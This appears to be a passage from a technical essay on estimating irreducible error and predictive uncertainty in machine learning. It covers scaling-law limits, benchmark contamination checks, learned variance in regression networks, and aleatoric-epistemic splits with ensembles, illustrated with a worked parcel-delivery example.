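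The constant E, the loss that the fitted curve approaches as models grow, is an extrapolation. Suppose models of size 1, 10 and 100 have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.40. The first tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.20. If each further tenfold increase lowers it by half as much as the one before, all the remaining increases together will lower it by another 0.20, so E is 2.20. If the largest model's loss had been 2.38, the same calculation would give 2.11, and a loss of 2.42 would give 2.27. An error of 0.02 in that one measurement therefore changes the estimate by about four times as much. More and larger models would reduce this sensitivity, but the estimate would still depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the largest of them.

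Even a perfectly fitted constant belongs to a particular setup:

- **The text.** Predictable text, such as legal boilerplate, has a lower entropy than poetry, so changing the mix changes E.
- **The tokens.** If a text has an entropy of 0.5 nats per character, the limit is 2.0 nats per token when tokens average four characters and 2.5 when they average five. The model is no worse in the second case, because it predicts more text at each step.
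- **The context.** A model that sees 10,000 preceding words has more input than one that sees 100, and its best achievable loss can only be equal or lower.
- **The family and the training method.** The curve approaches the best that this kind of model can do, which may be worse than the true conditional distribution.

Because of the last point, a correctly extrapolated E is at least as high as the entropy, so a better design may reach a loss below E without going below the entropy. Repeated passages can't be used to measure the gap between E and the entropy, because a passage of a thousand words almost never occurs twice with different continuations.

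### When a score passes the limit

If a model scores beyond the estimated limit, and luck and a change of conditions can be ruled out, then the estimate or the test result is wrong. For CIFAR-10 and most of the chemistry data sets, the error was more likely in the estimate. For language models, there is often good reason to suspect the test.

The text used to train language models may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly available models, given a few examples from a benchmark, write out other complete test questions with their answers. It proposes recalculating each score with every leaked question marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 questions leaked, and a model answers 80 correctly, including all 20 that leaked. Its adjusted score is 60%. This correction is harsh because the model might have answered some of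 the 20 without having seen them. It scored 75% on the 80 questions that did not leak.

Another check is to reword the questions. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (2025) tested 32 models on modest rewordings of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Scores fell by 2.75% on average, and the difference was statistically significant for more than 80% of the models. A drop suggests a model depends on the original wording, but rewording can also make a question harder or less clear.

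A score can still be inflated after the leaked items are removed. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public collection of brain scans in which some test images also appeared in the training data. The best model scored 0.950 both with and without those images. But the training and test sets still contained other images of the same patients, and the source of a scan still gave information about its label. On a separate collection, one hand-designed network scored 0.294, worse than chance.

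According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), keeping the test set private closes only one route to inflated scores, partly because models working as agents can also come across answers during the test. *The Contamination Paradox* describes evidence that scores rise with the number of copies of a benchmark in the training text, but also evidence that the effect is close to zero in models trained the way leading systems are.

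Leaks and bad labels can occur in the same data. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports on an audit of 51 data sets that found both conflicting labels and overlap between training and test data. Conflicting labels raise the lowest achievable error, while overlap lowers the measured error, so each can mask the other's effect.

Comparing a model's score with the limit detects a leak only if the leak pushes the score past the limit. Suppose the Bayes error is 0.25 and a model has an error of 0.40 on questions it has never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, its measured error is 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28. Because this is still above 0.25, the comparison would not reveal the leak, and the model would seem close to the best possible.

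## Whether the uncertainty that models report matches the true spread

Many models report an uncertainty with every prediction. If the courier firm's model correctly reported a variance of 0.40 for the example address, the firm would know the limit there without soft labels or repeated deliveries. But a model learns the variance around its own prediction, so if the prediction is off, the reported variance includes that error.

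### How a network learns a variance

A regression network can output two numbers for each input, a predicted mean ŷ(x) and a variance v(x). Developers often train both on the log loss of a normal distribution, which is, up to a constant,

(y − ŷ(x))² / (2v(x)) + ½ log v(x)

The first term penalises a small variance where errors are large, and the second penalises a large variance everywhere. The method goes back to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend.

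Now hold the prediction ŷ fixed and average the loss over cases that share x. The average of (Y − ŷ)² is σ²(x) + (μ(x) − ŷ)², by the formula for the squared error of an arbitrary prediction. Call this S. The expected loss is S/(2v) + ½ log v, and its slope as v changes is (v − S)/(2v²). The slope is negative when v is below S and positive when v is above it, so the best variance is

v = σ²(x) + (μ(x) − ŷ(x))²

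If the network predicts 2.9 hours at the example address, the best variance is 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56. More deliveries will not bring the best variance down to 0.40 while the prediction stays at 2.9.

The 0.56 correctly describes the network's own errors. A normal 90% interval with mean 2.9 and variance 0.56 would cover about 92% of parcels. But if the firm read 0.56 as the spread of delivery times, it would wrongly conclude that only new inputs could reduce the error, when a better prediction would reduce it to 0.40.

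Two papers state this result differently. *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the learned variance as the average of (y − ŷ)² plus the noise variance, which agrees with the derivation because its y is the output without its noise. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) cites that formula, but its y includes the noise, so the version in the main text counts the noise twice and would give 0.96 for the parcel. The version in the appendix is correct.

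Training the predicted mean ŷ and variance v together can also slow the correction of a wrong mean. The slope of the expected loss with respect to ŷ is (ŷ − μ)/v, where μ is the true mean, so a larger v makes the slope smaller. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 1 hour. The best v for that prediction is 1.01, which gives a slope of about 1, compared with 100 if v equalled the true variance. *CAAL* (2026) describes this as a known problem in noisy regions, but it can also affect a region with little noise, as in this example, once the network has learned a large variance there.

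Overfitting instead makes the reported variance too low. Suppose the firm predicts the average of four past deliveries and estimates the variance from the same four. The estimate averages 0.30 when the true variance is 0.40, because the prediction was fitted to those deliveries. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) proposes fitting the variance afterwards, on data not used to train the mean predictor. This removes the downward error, but the estimate then averages 0.50, because it includes the 0.10 that comes from estimating the mean with four deliveries.

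### Splitting the uncertainty with several models

A single predictive distribution cannot show how much of its spread is noise and how much is ignorance. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves this with a normal forecast of variance s². For any number a between 0 and s², the same forecast could come from an uncertain mean with variance a plus noise with variance s² − a. A forecast with variance 0.50 could therefore mean 0.40 of noise and 0.10 of ignorance, or the reverse.

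Researchers therefore use several models. In a deep ensemble, they train the same network several times on the same data from different random starting weights. In a Bayesian network, they draw many settings of the weights from a posterior, a distribution over the settings that fit the data. If model m predicts a mean ŷₘ and a variance vₘ, the variance of the combined forecast splits into

total = (average of vₘ) + (variance of ŷₘ)

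If we treat the choice of model as an unrecorded variable, the law of total variance splits the total predictive variance into the average of the models' variances and the variance of their means. Researchers report the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose three networks predict 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 hours for the example address, and each has learned the best variance for its own prediction, giving 0.49, 0.56 and 0.65. The aleatoric estimate is the average of these variances, 0.567, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the three predictions, 0.007. The true variance of delivery times is 0.40, and the combined prediction of 2.9 has an excess risk of 0.16. The split counts almost all of the avoidable error as noise because the three networks are wrong in the same direction.

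For categories, researchers usually split the entropy. If q̄ is the average of the models' forecasts qₘ, then

entropy of q̄ = (average entropy of qₘ) + (average divergence of qₘ from q̄)

The last term is the mutual information between the output and the choice of model. If two networks forecast 0.2 and 0.5 for "out", the average forecast of 0.35 has an entropy of 0.65 nats, of which 0.60 counts as aleatoric and 0.05 as epistemic.

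A shared error distorts this split too, but it can make the aleatoric estimate either too high or too low. If both networks forecast 0.5 at the example address, the aleatoric estimate is 0.69 nats, above the true entropy of 0.61. If both forecast 0.1, the estimate is 0.33, far below the true value. The epistemic estimate is zero in both cases, although the divergence from the true probabilities is 0.08 nats in the first and 0.15 in the second.

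Such estimates leave out the learner's bias because calculating it requires the Bayes-optimal prediction, which is unknown (*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, 2026).

### A curve that is hard to learn

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman tested these estimates on simulated data with a known f(y|x). The inputs lie between 0 and 1 and follow a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which favours large values. The output is

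y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve completes more than seven oscillations, and the noise is tiny, with a variance of 0.0016 at x = 0.2. Only about 18% of the inputs fall in this region, or about 18 in a training set of 100. To the right of 0.4 the curve is smooth and easy to learn, but the noise variance rises to 1.

A deep ensemble of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, missed the oscillations on the left. It reported far more aleatoric uncertainty there than the data contained, while its epistemic estimate stayed low. It follows from the derivation that a network that predicted zero throughout the oscillating region would learn a variance near 0.5, the average of a squared sine, which is about 300 times the true noise variance at x = 0.2. If all ten networks did the same, their disagreement would be zero.

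As the training set grew from 50 to 500 cases, the epistemic estimate fell everywhere, and the aleatoric estimate improved on the right but stayed too high on the left. A firm relying on these estimates would stop collecting data where the model was most wrong.

The ensemble's epistemic estimate understated even the learner's variance, because all ten members were trained on the same data set. To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks on 20 simulated data sets. With 100 training cases, the variance averaged 0.041 across these networks, compared with 0.007 for the ensemble. With 500 cases, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

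Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on removable uncertainty. But in their own results with 100 training cases, two Bayesian methods reported average epistemic variances of 2.131 and 4.211, about 50 and 100 times the variance across the 200 networks. The paper attributes such high values to the methods' failure to learn the data. Depending on the method, the estimates can be six times too low or a hundred times too high, so they don't reliably bound the uncertainty in either direction.

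### Subtracting the error

Zhang and colleagues had diagnosed the inflated variance two years earlier. In one of their tests, the true curve was x(1 + sin x), the training set had 1,000 cases, and they fitted the variance after the prediction model. The table shows the variance that each method reported:

| True noise variance | Bayesian network, standard | Bayesian network, denoised | Ensemble, standard | Ensemble, denoised |
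|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.12 | 2.53 | 1.77 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 1.87 | 2.60 | 2.28 |
| 8.0 | 10.35 | 9.03 | 10.54 | 9.34 |

The standard estimates are too high by 1.6 to 2.5 at every noise level, as one would expect if the excess is the prediction model's squared error, which adds to the noise instead of multiplying it. At a true variance of 0.5, the reported noise is about five times the true value.

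Their remedy estimates the noise in each training case and subtracts it from the recorded output. The noise estimates, once scaled, must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across cases. When the noise variance is the same everywhere, the resulting variance estimate is the variance of the residuals, which equals the noise variance plus the variance of the model's errors. The standard method instead adds the mean square of those errors to the noise variance.

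The remedy therefore removes only the error that all cases share. If the firm's model predicted 0.4 hours too high at every address, the denoised estimate would be the correct 0.40. But if it predicted 0.4 hours too high at half the addresses and 0.4 too low at the rest, the errors would average zero and the estimate would still be 0.56. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is still biased. For noise that varies with the input, they apply the requirement separately within segments of the data, and they note that the estimates are worse where the prediction model is biased.

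Other repairs improve the predicted mean first. Nix and Weigend suggested a warm-up period, and later researchers changed the loss so that a large variance would weaken the learning of the mean less. Jiménez and colleagues point out that none of these repairs changes the formula for v. The repairs help only by bringing ŷ(x) closer to μ(x).

### Regret as a yardstick

Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that true uncertainty cannot be observed, so an estimate cannot be tested against it. If a model is 98% confident that a person is a manager, one can check whether the person is a manager, but not whether 98% was the right confidence. Researchers have therefore mostly judged estimates of epistemic uncertainty by their usefulness for other tasks, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which cases to label.

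A more direct test compares the estimate with the excess risk at x, also called the regret. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) shows that the usual epistemic measures are predictions of the regret. With squared error, a Bayesian model predicts the average of the possible means, so its expected regret is the variance of those means, which is the epistemic term of the variance split. With log loss, the expected regret is the mutual information. Both results average over the model's own posterior, so they hold for the real regret only if the posterior is sound. The three networks in the parcel example in effect predicted a regret of 0.007 when the real regret was 0.16.

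Paplhám and colleagues measured the real regret of fourteen methods on image data sets with several human labels per image, treating the annotators' answers as f(y|x). They ranked the images by each method's epistemic estimate, let the method abstain on the images with the highest estimates, and averaged the regret over the rest. They then compared the resulting ranking of methods with the rankings from the usual tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two tasks rank the methods identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated:

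| Task compared with the regret test | CIFAR-10H | Median of other image sets | Face ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unfamiliar images | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 and 0.47 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Abstaining to lower the total loss | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

(Where there are two figures, the first is for images similar to the training set and the second for very different ones.)

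The low correlations are expected, because each task has a different ideal score. The ideal score for spotting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the two sources, and doesn't depend on the output. The ideal score for choosing which input to label is how much the label would improve predictions over all future cases. An address with a very poor forecast and one parcel a year has high regret, but another delivery record from it may improve future predictions very little.

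Paplhám and colleagues attribute the agreement in the last row to the data, since on most of these sets the images with the highest total loss also have the highest regret. On one set of tree photographs where the two differ, the correlation falls to 0.25. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the aleatoric part doesn't matter.

The CIFAR-10H figures are also distorted because the networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels, whose conditional distribution differs from that of the CIFAR-10H annotators' answers. A network that correctly names a blurry animal with near certainty has regret when measured against those answers, because the annotators were unsure. Regret makes up 69% of the networks' log loss on this set, and some of it probably comes from this mismatch. On other image sets, where the researchers could also train on the annotators' answers, doing so cut regret's median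 share of log loss from 59% to 37%.

Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates help. They prove that when a firm wants to limit both total loss and regret, the best rule abstains when a weighted sum of the *true* aleatoric and epistemic parts is too high. Combining the methods' estimates in this way helped little. On the two data sets where total loss and regret differ clearly, the best weighted sum came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than the better of the two estimates alone.

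### Inputs that the model has never met

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in a position paper that no uncertainty derived from the predictive distribution is enough. For an ensemble of M networks, the epistemic term of the entropy split cannot exceed log M, or 1.61 nats for five networks, so inputs that differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are may get similar estimates.

With two possible outputs, the cap doesn't constrain an ensemble of two or more networks, because no entropy can exceed log 2. With more outputs, adding networks raises the cap. The stronger argument is that disagreement measures only how far the existing networks differ, so it is zero when all of them are confident in the same wrong answer.

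Researchers trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Removing the images with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy on the rest less than removing those with the highest estimated aleatoric uncertainty. Removing images with a low p(x) · f(y|x), calculated with the true frequency of each kind of input, worked much better, but this was an idealised test because nobody knows those frequencies in practice.

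Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a model should estimate the joint distribution p(x, y), and so also how common an input is. Once x is known, p(x) is irrelevant to prediction only for someone who knows f(y|x). A firm that must estimate f(y|x) from addresses within 10 kilometres has good reason to distrust its forecast for one 60 kilometres away, and a low p(x) would show that the address is unusual.

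They concede that p(x) is very hard to learn for complex data such as images, and that generative models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They also accept that a joint distribution does not show whether uncertainty comes from noise, limited data or an odd input. A joint distribution would also not have caught the error in the parcel example, where the firm often delivers to the address and the forecast of 2.9 hours is still wrong.

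### Does the split help in choosing what to label?

The strongest case for separating epistemic uncertainty from noise is active learning, in which a developer pays for labels and wants to choose the most useful cases. Labeling cases that are merely noisy would waste money. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) reports that choosing by total variance spends much of the budget on noisy regions. It also finds that choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone avoids those regions so thoroughly that the network gets too few examples to learn the noise.

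In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of separating noise from model error exactly. They generated images with normalizing flows, generative models that give the exact probability of each image, so they could calculate f(y|x) and each network's divergence from it. Choosing which images to label by this divergence used labels more efficiently than choosing by standard scores, which combine noise and model error.

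The data also show that a loss curve can hide how far a network's predictions are from f(y|x). On generated animal faces, where the entropy of f(y|x) is only 0.012 nats, the average divergence of one kind of network fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats as the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, while that of another kind fell only from 0.131 to 0.117.

These gains depend on knowing f(y|x), which no one knows outside a simulation, and they did not carry over to human labels. Paplhám and colleagues also chose labels by the true regret, measured against the annotators' answers. On the seven image sets large enough for the test, this did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, and choosing by the entropy of the forecast generally did better. On face ages, the true regret beat random choice, but standard scores did better. The two papers' results may differ because generated images have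 so little noise, but nobody has tested that explanation.

When the split between epistemic uncertainty and noise has to be estimated, using it to choose which points to label brings small gains. Bergna and colleagues trained networks to estimate the split on synthetic tasks with known noise. They then compared choosing points by the epistemic part with choosing by total variance, using five real data sets and two kinds of network. After they started from 1,024 labels and added another 1,024, choosing by the epistemic part did better in 20 of 30 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they apply three measures of error to the same ten pairs of models. On California house prices, the typical error was 0.4772 instead of 0.4783, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage was clearer in tuning the settings of other models, where test results are noisy.

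*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several epistemic measures and found that the one based on zero-one loss worked best for choosing which examples to label. This measure is zero when all models agree on the most probable class. On other tasks the evidence is mixed. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found a single network highly competitive with ensembles and other methods at deciding when to abstain, a task they scored by total uncertainty. In tests that used epistemic estimates, deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single network at spotting images very different from the training set.

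The split could also help decide whether to collect more cases or record more inputs. *JUCAL* suggests comparing the two parts over a whole data set, then collecting more labelled cases if the epistemic part dominates or recording more inputs if the aleatoric part does. With the three networks that reported 0.567 aleatoric and 0.007 epistemic, the firm would start recording the weather and leave its model alone, although a better model would remove 0.16 of the error without any new input.

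If some addresses receive many parcels, the firm can check the model's reported noise against actual deliveries. The variance among 50 deliveries to the example address estimates σ²(x) without relying on any prediction, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the model reports 0.56 there and the deliveries have a variance of about 0.40, the difference is probably the model's own error.
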